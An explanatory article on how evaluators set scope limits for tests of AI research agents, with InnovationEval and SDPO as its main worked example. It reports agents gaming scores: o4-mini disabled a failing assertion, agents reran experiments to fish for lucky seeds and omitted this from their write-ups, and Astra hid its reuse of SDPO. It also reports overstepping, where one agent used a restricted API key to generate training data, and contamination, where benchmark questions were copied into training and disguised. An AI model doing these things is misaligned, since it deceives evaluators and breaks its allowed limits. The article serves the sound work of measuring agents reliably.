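# Designing scope limits for evaluations of AI research agents

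## Why a high score need not mean a discovery

An AI research agent is a program that does machine-learning research by writing code, running it and using the results to decide what to try next. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the code. Other software runs it, returns the output and stores earlier attempts. Agents built on the same language model can use different search strategies. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents, including The AI Scientist, AIDE and OpenEvolve, all running on GPT-5.4 so that any gap in results would reflect the search strategy and not the model.

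Laboratories and outside evaluators test AI research agents to learn how much of the research AI could do by itself. If AI systems can invent better ways of training AI systems, each generation could speed up the next, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Invention is hard to measure directly, so many tests give the agent an existing method and require it to produce something that scores higher. A higher score can come from a discovery, but it can also come from copying, luck or a tampered scorer. Evaluators write rules called scope limits to keep gains from these other sources out of the result.

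### How an evaluation works

RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on December 2, 2026, follows a typical pattern. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks drawn from ten areas of AI research. In each task, the agent starts with instructions, rules, code, data and a working baseline, the existing method and score it has to beat. It works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and can use at most 12 H100-hours of compute (one H100-hour is an hour's work by one Nvidia H100 chip). Within that limit, it can edit the code, train models and run a validation script any number of times to check its progress.

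The attempt ends when the agent stops or the time runs out. The resulting submission consists of a method, a recipe for reproducing it and a written summary. Scale copies only the submission into a clean environment and scores it on a test the agent has never seen. The harness is the code and environment that run the agent, execute its submission and compute the score.

RSI Bench scores measure how much of the gap above a baseline an agent closes. On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% has closed (74 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap to a perfect score. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap across all the tasks.

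Other evaluations use different setups. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents can attempt up to ten solutions in 24 hours. For each one, they submit predictions for a set of test cases and receive a single number. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts only source code. For most tasks, it uses that code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and it gives the original code the same hardware, time and scorer. Apart from chance, any difference in score then comes from what the agent changed.

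The target varies too. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses a suite called AIRS-Bench, in which the agent gets no baseline code and the yardstick is the best published result. Some evaluators instead choose one human-made method as the yardstick, the reference method, and report how much of its improvement the agent matched:

share of the reference gain = (agent score − baseline score) / (reference score − baseline score)

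### How developers train a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but follows instructions poorly.

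Post-training is the training that follows pre-training. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its score for each attempt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, and less from making models larger. Post-training experiments are also far cheaper than pre-training experiments, which makes post-training a convenient subject for a test of research ability.

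Synthetic data are training examples that a model or program produces, rather than ones people write or collect from the world. For example, a program might generate arithmetic problems with their answers, or a language model might write practice questions.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a developer might have a strong model solve ten thousand mathematics problems and then train a small model to imitate the solutions. The small model can improve a great deal this way without anyone learning anything new about how to train models.

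### Four ways to gain ten points

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a small language model that correctly answers 50 of the 100 questions on a mathematics test. The task is to find a new post-training algorithm that raises the score to 60. Such an algorithm is the intended innovation, the discovery that the evaluator designed the task to detect. Four agents attempt the task, and all report a score of 60.

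| What the agent did | Does the model answer 60 questions correctly? | Would a fresh training run do so again? | Did the agent find a new algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devised a better way for the model to learn from its failed attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained the model on solutions copied from a stronger model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ran the baseline method many times and submitted the best result | Yes, on that run | Probably not | No |
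| Altered the scorer so that it accepts blank answers | No | No | No |

The agent that altered the scorer did not improve its model, so its score of 60 is false. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a comparable case in a test of software repair. The agent was supposed to fix a bug, but the automatic grader could only check whether the program passed its tests. The bug caused the failure of an assertion, a line of code that halts the program when something is wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini model passed the tests by disabling the assertion and leaving the bug in place.

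With the repeated runs the scorer works properly and the trouble is chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. The same method scores differently on different seeds. To keep the sums easy, imagine that the baseline model has an even chance on every question each time someone retrains it. One run then reaches 60 about 3% of the time, but the best of 24 runs does so about half the time, and the best of 100 about 94% of the time. Real models get many questions right or wrong on every run, so their scores vary less than this, but picking the best of many runs still inflates the result. Agents do this in practice: in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model,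 as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

Copying from a stronger model is harder to object to. The trained model does answer 60 questions correctly, would do so again if retrained, and would satisfy a customer who wanted a better mathematics model. But the evaluator has learned only that the agent can carry out a standard procedure. Copying is a trivial route, meaning a way to reach the target score without the intended kind of innovation, whether or not the rules forbid it. "Trivial" refers here to the inventiveness required, since generating and cleaning a good set of examples can still take considerable skill.

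In AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could design training algorithms, but more than half of the submissions that changed anything (141 of 263) left the learning procedure as it was. These submissions adjusted such things as training budgets and hyperparameters, the settings that an algorithm takes as given. They averaged 0.126 on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The 122 submissions that did change how the model learns averaged 0.226. In this suite, then, the score gave some indication of how deep the changes were, but only when averaged over many submissions. The researchers had to classify each agent's code to find out what it had done.

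### Why a definition of cheating does not settle the matter

An evaluator might hope to avoid these problems by banning cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, says an AI model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluator intended to measure and how the task works, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The paper divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

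An agent that alters the scorer is plainly exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Chance is only sometimes exploited, as when an agent deliberately reruns the baseline and hides the failures. An agent that trains once and gets a lucky seed hasn't exploited anything, but its score is still misleading.

For the copied solutions, the answer depends on what the evaluator meant to measure. NIST explicitly judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether it breaks a written rule or what the model itself understood. That standard is sensible for a bug-fixing test, where everyone knows what fixing a bug means. It helps less when the instruction is to improve a model by post-training, because competent people doing that job routinely use synthetic data. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls synthetic data "key to post-training".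 Developers use language models to write new training questions, answer them, compare the answers and filter out the bad ones. Lambert judges that distillation from stronger models now produces better examples of how to follow instructions than most human writers can supply at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems.

Some evaluations deliberately test this data work. *InnovatorBench* includes data construction and augmentation among its research tasks, along with the design of rewards and loss functions (the formulas that measure a model's errors during training). Chi and colleagues describe RSIBench-Data as freezing the rest of the post-training system so that only decisions about data can vary. An agent that assembled an excellent set of model-written solutions would be doing what the evaluator wanted in RSIBench-Data, but the same work would make the result meaningless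 in a test of algorithmic invention. CAISI's definition allows for both verdicts, but only after the evaluator has decided what the test is for.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its definition more openly on that prior decision. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if the agent uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside the task's scope or against the rules. This definition works for AISI's cybersecurity tests because each already has a defined scope. Without one, an evaluator could apply only the part about explicit rules.

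Telling the agent to "discover a new algorithm" does not define a scope either. Suppose an agent devises a filter that picks which of the model's own answers to train on. Reviewers could disagree about whether that is a new algorithm or data work. Even in AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues place data and algorithms on separate levels when they set out the problem, but include changes to the data when they count submissions that changed how the model learns.

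This problem predates research agents. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without producing the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Altering a scorer is also specification gaming, as is copying a stronger model's solutions when the evaluator wanted an invention but specified only a target score.

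Krakovna and colleagues also point out that unexpected solutions are sometimes valuable. Their example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They place Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum and say that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. This problem is worse for a test of invention, because a real discovery will also be something the evaluator did not expect. Someone has to decide how to distinguish the two, preferably before seeing the results.

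### Scope limits and the decisions behind them

A scope limit is a rule about which changes an agent may make in a research evaluation, or which gains the evaluator will credit. In the mathematics example, one limit might be "Do not train on text written by any model other than the one you were given." The evaluator could instead permit such text and subtract its effect afterwards. Suppose an agent combines a new loss function with copied solutions and raises the score from 50 to 60. Reviewers then run an ablation, in which they remove one change, here the copied solutions, and retrain the model. The new score is 53. The in-scope gain, which is the improvement that remains without the out-of-scope changes, is therefore 3 of the original 10 points. If the reference method also reaches 60, the agent's share of the reference gain falls from 100% to 30%.

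Limits have a cost. A ban on all model-written text would exclude distillation, but it would also exclude ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. An evaluator therefore has several decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. What is the intended innovation, and does work with synthetic data belong to it?
2. Which parts of the system may the agent change? Candidates include the training data, the loss function, the model's structure and the way the model produces answers after training.
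3. How will the test environment enforce the limit? A written ban on using a stronger model differs from a sandbox in which the agent cannot reach one.
4. How many seeds must a result survive, how much computation may the agent's method use, and which operations count towards its running time?
5. What happens when an agent finds a route that the rules did not foresee? The evaluator can let the score stand, discount it, or change the rules and run the test again.
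6. How much of each submission must a person read, and do the limits make that reading any shorter?
7. What can the evaluator conclude from a score that survives all of this, and what from a low one?

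## Epoch AI's InnovationEval as a worked example

InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can devise a machine-learning technique as effective as one that human researchers recently published. Epoch AI released the first results in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the agents that attempted the task without knowing the human technique. It achieved either 35% or 15% of the human researchers' gain, depending on which of its improvements count and how much training time the comparison allows.

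### The task

According to Owen and Bye, earlier work had shown that AI could do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and optimise a metric that someone else had defined, but it was still unclear whether AI could carry out a research project from beginning to end. To test this, Epoch asked each agent to develop a novel post-training technique. The agent had to come up with the idea, write the code, run experiments, analyse the results and keep revising until it succeeded or gave up.

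The agent was meant to innovate by devising an algorithm. Raising its score by assembling better training data would mostly have confirmed an ability that Owen and Bye already assumed agents had.

Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training algorithm, as its reference method. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO in January 2026, too late for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to have seen it in training. The agents' technique only had to be new to them, so an agent that independently reinvented SDPO would have passed. Using a published method also makes failure easier to interpret. Epoch knew that a better algorithm existed and how much it gained, so a failed attempt could not mean that there was nothing to find.

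Epoch took two precautions against trivial routes to success. It ran the agents in a sandbox without internet access, so they could not look up the paper. It also gave them a strong existing method to beat, because an agent can improve on a weak baseline without inventing anything, for example by fixing a badly chosen setting.

Each agent could use up to 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI training chip running for an hour). That is 250 times the limit for a task in RSI Bench, though the chips may differ. In Hübotter and colleagues' science experiments, each training run took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours, so 3,000 GPU-hours would cover about 125 such runs. An agent could use that much compute to carry out a real research programme, but also to rerun the same experiment until the score looks good.

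### How the reference method works

SDPO addresses a weakness in a common form of reinforcement learning. Suppose that a language model is learning to write programs. The model attempts a problem, software runs the attempt against a set of tests, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Hübotter and colleagues used as their baseline, has the model attempt the same problem several times and then compares the rewards:

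advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the successful attempts and less likely to write ones like the failed attempts.

This signal is crude. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt. If a long program fails because of one wrong character, training discourages the whole program, including the correct parts. And if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though the error messages may show exactly what went wrong.

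A stronger model could give more precise guidance by indicating, token by token, what it would have written instead. That is distillation, and it is no help to a developer who wants to go beyond the best model available. SDPO obtains the same kind of guidance from the model that is being trained, by showing it what happened to its first attempt:

1. The model, in the role of student, writes several answers to a question.
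2. The environment checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The training program builds a new prompt from the question and the feedback. If another answer in the group was correct, the program can include it as a sample solution.
4. The same model, now in the role of teacher, reads the new prompt. It does not write a fresh answer. It goes through the student's original answer and computes how probable each token would be, given the feedback.
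5. Training moves the student's probabilities, which it assigns without the feedback, towards the teacher's.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, writes a function whose range ends at n + 1, which includes n because Python ranges stop just before their end point. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model acts as teacher, its predictions differ from the original answer mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

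The advantage in SDPO belongs to a single token:

advantage of a token = log (teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The advantage is log(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2, so training makes the plus sign less likely at that point. If both give the word "return" a probability of 0.99, its advantage is zero and training doesn't change its probability.

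The calculation covers the tokens that the student could have written as well as those it did write. At each position *t* in the answer, SDPO compares the student's full set of probabilities with the teacher's, and training reduces the total difference:

loss = Σ<sub>t</sub> KL(student<sub>t</sub> ‖ teacher<sub>t</sub>), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*(*i*) log(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and equals zero when the two are identical. The training program treats the teacher's side of the formula as fixed. Otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback, which would make the teacher's distribution more like the student's.

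### What SDPO gained

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, the only feedback from the environment was whether an answer was right, so SDPO used the model's own correct answers as feedback on its wrong ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tests, against 66.6% for GRPO.

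The researchers compared SDPO with a strong baseline, after adding several recent improvements to GRPO and searching for its best settings. To find where the gain came from, they also tested a variant that averaged the teacher's judgements into a single number for each answer, which is as coarse as GRPO's signal. This variant still beat GRPO, so part of the gain comes from the richer feedback and the rest from applying it token by token. An agent could therefore discover part of SDPO and honestly earn part of its gain.

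After five hours of training, SDPO outperformed GRPO in seven of the ten combinations of model and subject in the science and tool-use tests. It did worse on biology with both models and on tool use with one. It also did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, apparently because weak models are bad at identifying their own mistakes. An evaluator who chose that model to reduce compute would have had no reference gain to measure against. The share formula divides by the reference gain, so it is unusable when that gain is zero or negative and unstable when it is small.

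A carelessly worded scope limit can also rule out the reference method. A rule against "distillation" would have banned SDPO, whose name includes the word. So would a rule against training on any model-written text, because the student model writes all the sample solutions SDPO uses. A rule against training on the outputs of *other* models would have allowed it. An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by checking the reference method against the draft rules before any agent starts work.

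### What the agents submitted

GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced a small improvement on the key metrics but made training much slower. Owen and Bye judge that the model seems to have achieved the improvement by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed a gain.

Both agents inflated their results in the same way. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated training runs with almost no changes, so that a lucky result could pass for an improvement. The transcripts show both recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol left them out.

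Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. They leave open how far it reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but they still exclude the gains as outside the task's scope. A scope limit is useful here because it lets the evaluator correct the score without settling what the agent was trying to do, though that question still matters to anyone studying whether AI systems can be trusted.

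The write-ups were also misleading about novelty. Both described their mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agent's reasoning showed that it had built on that work. A reader would not have learned that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, though Owen and Bye do not accuse the write-ups of direct falsehood.

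To apply a scope limit by subtracting the out-of-scope part of a gain, an evaluator has to know which changes the agent made and how much each contributed. These write-ups were unreliable on both points. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which "undercuts the value of using AI for R&D."

### Calculating Sol's share

Epoch's summary reports Sol's result as a share of SDPO's gain, without the underlying scores. Invented scores make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the baseline scores 40 and SDPO scores 50, so that the reference gain is 10 points. On the generous reading, Sol's method would then score 43.5:

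(43.5 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 35%

The stricter reading counts only the in-scope part of Sol's method and compares scores at similar wall-clock times, meaning after similar amounts of real elapsed time. On the same scale, Sol would score 41.5:

(41.5 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 15%

The generous figure falls by 20 percentage points, more than half of its total. The drop combines the removal of out-of-scope gains with the adjustment for slower training, so neither accounts for all of it.

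Training time matters because a slow method uses hours that the baseline could have spent on further training. Which method comes out ahead can also depend on when they are compared. In the SDPO paper, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on materials science questions. GRPO led SDPO by 74.3% to 72.1% after one hour, but SDPO led by 78.4% to 77.1% after five hours. An evaluator who compared them only after one hour would have found that SDPO, the reference method, performed worse than GRPO.

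The slowness of Sol's method was a real disadvantage relative to SDPO, the method it was supposed to match. Time-matching can put new ideas at a disadvantage, because the first version of a method is often slow and an engineer may later make it much faster. But Epoch was comparing two new methods, and SDPO adds little to the training time because its teacher only scores answers that the student has already written, which takes far less time than writing new ones.

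The 15% measures how much of the improvement came from permitted kinds of change, not how much Sol invented. A change can fall within the scope limit and still be unoriginal, as Sol's apparently was. Owen and Bye credit Sol with 15% of the gain but conclude that neither agent produced a useful innovation. An agent might also devise an original algorithm that gains nothing, and its share would be zero. An evaluator who wants to know about invention therefore has to examine where the ideas came from, whatever the in-scope share is.

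Small shares are also sensitive to chance because the formula divides by the reference gain, which is often small. On LiveCodeBench, SDPO's published gain over GRPO was 7.6 percentage points. If that were the reference gain, a lucky run that added one point to an agent's score would add 13 percentage points to its share. In the science and tool-use tests, the average gain was 3.6 points, so the same one-point fluctuation would add 28. An evaluator should hesitate to treat the difference between a 5% share and a 15% share as meaningful unless it holds up over repeated runs.

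Sol falls well short of SDPO on either reading, so the scope rulings changed its score but not the conclusion. They would have mattered far more if the generous figure had been 110% and the strict one 40%. Publishing both figures, as Epoch did, shows readers how much the result depends on the evaluator's judgement.

### Agents that already knew the method

While Epoch was finishing the evaluation, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. The training data for both models probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch tested them anyway, and also reran Fable 5, this time with the text of the paper.

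| Agent | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Details from its training data | The highest score, but short of SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Details from its training data | Tried SDPO, abandoned it and fell short |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | The full paper | Fell short of SDPO |

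Astra built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. When it described the work, it didn't mention SDPO or say that it had started from an existing method. But it searched the starting code for "SDPO" during the implementation, and Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorisation. Someone who saw only the scores would have ranked Astra as the most inventive agent.

CAISI calls this solution contamination. The sandbox could not prevent it because the information was in Astra's weights. The search for "SDPO" was an unusually clear sign of it. Another agent might reuse an idea it partly remembers without writing down its name, and a reviewer reading the transcript would have trouble telling that apart from a discovery.

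The safest protection is to choose a reference method published after the model's training data ends, but the evaluation then goes out of date quickly. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, and by October the newest models had probably trained on it. To test whether those models can invent a method, Epoch would need a more recent paper, and then another for the next models. Results from successive versions would also be hard to compare, since matching one paper may be much easier than matching the next.

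Evaluators can avoid the problem by using unpublished research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, took its research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Those papers' authors then reviewed what the agents produced. This approach depends on researchers who will share unfinished work, so it may be hard to repeat on a large scale.

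### Separating invention from execution

The contaminated runs are useless as tests of invention, but they help to explain the uncontaminated ones. An agent that starts from nothing has to come up with a good idea and make it work. If it fails, the score does not show which part went wrong. Sol might never have thought of anything as good as SDPO, or it might have thought of something just as good, implemented it badly and discarded it.

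Giving the agent the paper removes the need for invention. If Fable 5 had matched SDPO once it had the paper, its earlier failure would have pointed to a shortage of ideas. It fell short both times, as did the newer models that remembered the paper. Owen and Bye take this to mean that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. The results cannot show how much a lack of ideas contributed, because weak execution alone would have caused the attempts made without the paper to fail.

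Fable 5.1 set out to implement SDPO, a method with a published record of success. Several of its experiments gave negative results, and it drew the wrong conclusion from them and gave the method up. It then submitted something else and presented one change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to the score.

SDPO is easy to get wrong because the teacher and the student are the same model, so the teacher shifts every time training changes the student. Hübotter and colleagues found that they had to stabilize the teacher. When they left it unrestrained, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 36.1%, below the 41.2% they got from GRPO, and training eventually broke down. When they froze the teacher at its starting weights, accuracy reached 48.8%. The best version, which let the teacher learn but held it close to its starting point, reached 50.6%. Someone who tried only the unrestrained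 version would have concluded, on good experimental evidence, that SDPO itself was worse than GRPO. Fable 5.1 may have failed for a quite different reason, but an agent that abandons ideas after a few bad runs will miss discoveries of this kind.

The teacher's prompt needed similar care. In another comparison, the model reached 48.3% accuracy when the teacher saw the error messages and a sample solution. When Hübotter and colleagues also showed the teacher the student's original answer, accuracy fell to 44.5% because the teacher became too inclined to agree with that answer. Few people would guess in advance that the extra information would make the method worse.

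*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study of unpublished NeurIPS submissions, seems at first to contradict Epoch's finding, because its agents appeared to have trouble with ideas rather than execution. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they completed all of the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

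The two results are easier to reconcile if "execution" includes more than writing working code. The agents' recurring failures in the study included poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, and ineffective backtracking from dead ends. Deciding whether a negative result discredits an idea or only one version of it takes similar judgement. Fable 5.1 could evidently run experiments, but it may have struggled to interpret them. A test that supplies the answer therefore measures research judgement as well as programming, so evaluators should not attribute a poor result to coding alone.

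### How far one task can go

InnovationEval's first version has one task and one reference method, and only two agents attempted it without prior knowledge of the answer. Owen and Bye describe the results as early and plan to expand and repeat the evaluation. For now, readers can't tell how much the results reflect the agents' general ability and how much they reflect the difficulty of matching SDPO in particular. An agent that did badly here might do well at finding a better loss function for image recognition or a faster optimiser.

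Broader evidence suggests that this outcome was unsurprising. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 agent solutions to AI research and development tasks, each the best of three attempts by one model at one task. The largest group, 111 solutions, added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel after human review. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to be exploiting a loophole in the evaluation than to have found a new approach that stood up to review.

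If agents produced novel methods at that rate on every task, two attempts would both fail to produce one about 98% of the time. So the failure of Sol and Fable 5 adds only a little to the evidence in *Beyond Final Scores* on how often agents innovate. InnovationEval contributes more by measuring how far one agent got towards a known target and documenting how both agents made their results look better than they were.

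The share also compares the agents with an unusually successful piece of human research. Many research projects fail, and SDPO became the reference method because it worked. A capable human researcher given the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours might well fall short of it too, so a share of 15% does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. To compare the agents with people, Epoch would need to give the same task to several human researchers who had not read the paper and score their work under the same scope limits.

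## Deciding whether synthetic data counts

When the rules let agents choose how to improve a model by post-training, they mostly change what the model learns from rather than how it learns. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, with almost complete freedom over methods and data. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only agents built on Anthropic's Claude models used reinforcement learning, as a second stage after fine-tuning. Agents often rewrote their training scripts several times, but they were adjusting data, settings and formatting.

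The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2% largely in this way. An evaluator who cares about invention therefore needs a rule about data, and must first ask what knowledge the data bring in.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Synthetic data can raise a score in several ways, each drawing on a different source of knowledge. Distillation transfers problem-solving skill from a stronger model, whose developers paid to train it outside the experiment. How much it transfers depends on what the agent can see. If the agent sees only the stronger model's text, it gets one token at each position. If it can also read the model's probabilities, it gets far more information from the same sentence. For example, the small model might learn that the next word was "so" with probability 0.6 and "therefore" with probability 0.3.

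PostTrainBench documents a case of forbidden distillation. Some of its tests use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the agents had a working OpenAI API key. The instructions allowed them to use the key only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the API to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several training attempts had failed, it ran a script that had GPT-4o mini write creative-writing examples. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

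An agent can also produce synthetic data without a second model. It runs on a language model much stronger than the one it is training, and it can write examples directly into a file. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 did this when preparing a small Google model for a test of health advice. It made up patients' remarks, such as "I've been having headaches for the past few days", and wrote suitable answers. The medical knowledge came from Opus 4.5's weights, so this was distillation with the agent as the teacher. Rank and colleagues describe this as something agents sometimes do and do not list it as a violation.

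Training examples that resemble the test give the model knowledge of the test. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the runs, and it raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Some of the flagged cases were plain copying. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Opus 4.6 embedded problems from a programming test in its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the examples look synthetic, but the logic and test cases were identical to the originals.

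Other cases were closer to ordinary research. Kimi K2.5 read the files of the health-advice test, worked out its mix of themes and marking criteria, and wrote training data to match. Opus 4.6 looked up which questions its model got wrong on a test of function calling (writing correct commands to other software) and generated practice examples for those failures. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination. But the instructions banned only training on test questions and answers, and the auditor's instructions allowed agents to view the questions. Developers also routinely study their models' failures. The problem is how closely the training data follows particular test items, and the written rule set no limit on that.

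An agent can also train a model on the model's own correct answers. The model attempts each question several times, a checker marks the attempts, and the agent keeps the ones that pass. The only new information is the checker's pass-or-fail verdict, at most one bit per answer, so this method cannot teach a solution that the model never finds. If a stronger model does the marking, its judgement affects the training data through the selection, even though it writes none of the text.

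Synthetic data sometimes adds hardly any knowledge to a model. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. In PostTrainBench, the untrained models averaged 7.5% when given the questions alone and 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so on average about two-thirds of the best agent's gain was available without any training. Almost any tidy set of examples can teach a model the right format, whoever writes them. An evaluator can remove this gain by starting from a model that already answers in the required format.

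### Whether data work is algorithmic innovation

One argument for crediting data work is that common measures of algorithmic progress already include it. Researchers often estimate that progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to reach an older model's score. The estimate combines everything except compute into one number, so it doesn't distinguish a cleaner dataset from a better learning rule. To the extent that past gains came from data, an evaluation that excludes data holds agents to a narrower standard than the one behind the historical trend. PostTrainBench provides a small-scale example. The score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 about six months later, while supervised fine-tuning remained the main method.

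Another argument is that the quality of synthetic data depends on the procedure that makes it, and that procedure is also an algorithm. *Autodata* compares two ways of generating training problems for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with GRPO in both cases. On computer-science research tasks, the model scored 0.774 with data from an agent-run procedure and 0.727 with data from a simpler one. On legal reasoning, the scores were 0.441 and 0.377, while a model about a hundred times larger scored 0.404 without this training. A rule that credited only changes to the training algorithm would give this work no credit. The *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* likewise include a paper on contrastive decoding for synthetic data, which changes how a model picks words when it writes training text.

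Some evaluators also have no reason to care where an improvement came from. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in a language model, and could propose both training methods and data. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to a test the agents had not optimised for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For someone who wants a more honest model, that transfer matters much more than who wrote the examples. OpenRSI, which scores agents against human recipes for building models, goes further by making synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks in five domains part of a post-training project.

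These are good reasons to test data work, but weaker reasons to count it in a test of algorithmic invention, because the gain depends heavily on which model generates the data. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, synthetic data only began to work in post-training when models of GPT-4's class arrived, since earlier ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write or supervise it. The same method could therefore fail with one generator and succeed with the next without any new idea. In an agent evaluation, a more knowledgeable agent could write better examples and score higher with an identical method, so the ranking would partly measure what the agents already know.

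Knowledge imported from a stronger model also has limited relevance to recursive self-improvement, because the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. A technique is more relevant if it still works when the model has to generate its own data.

Some evidence also suggests that data work and algorithm work require different abilities. *InnovatorBench* scales its scores so that the baseline gets about 0 and the human reference solution about 80. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, averaged between 23 and 31 on the three kinds of data task, but 13 on designing loss functions and 12 on designing rewards. *InnovatorBench* suggests that data tasks tolerate small errors, whereas a slightly wrong loss function can ruin a training run.

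They then gave the same agent a hint that described the reference solution. Its score on loss functions rose from 13 to 23, and its score on rewards from 12 to 15. On building datasets it fell from 25 to 15, and on augmenting them (adding to or enriching existing data) from 23 to 1. According to the researchers, the hint saved the agent from having to find an idea in the algorithm tasks, but in the data tasks the agent copied the hint rigidly and made coding errors. Each category has only two to five tasks, and a single task accounts for three-quarters of the fall in augmentation, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, a total that mixed the two kinds of work could rise without any improvement in algorithm design.

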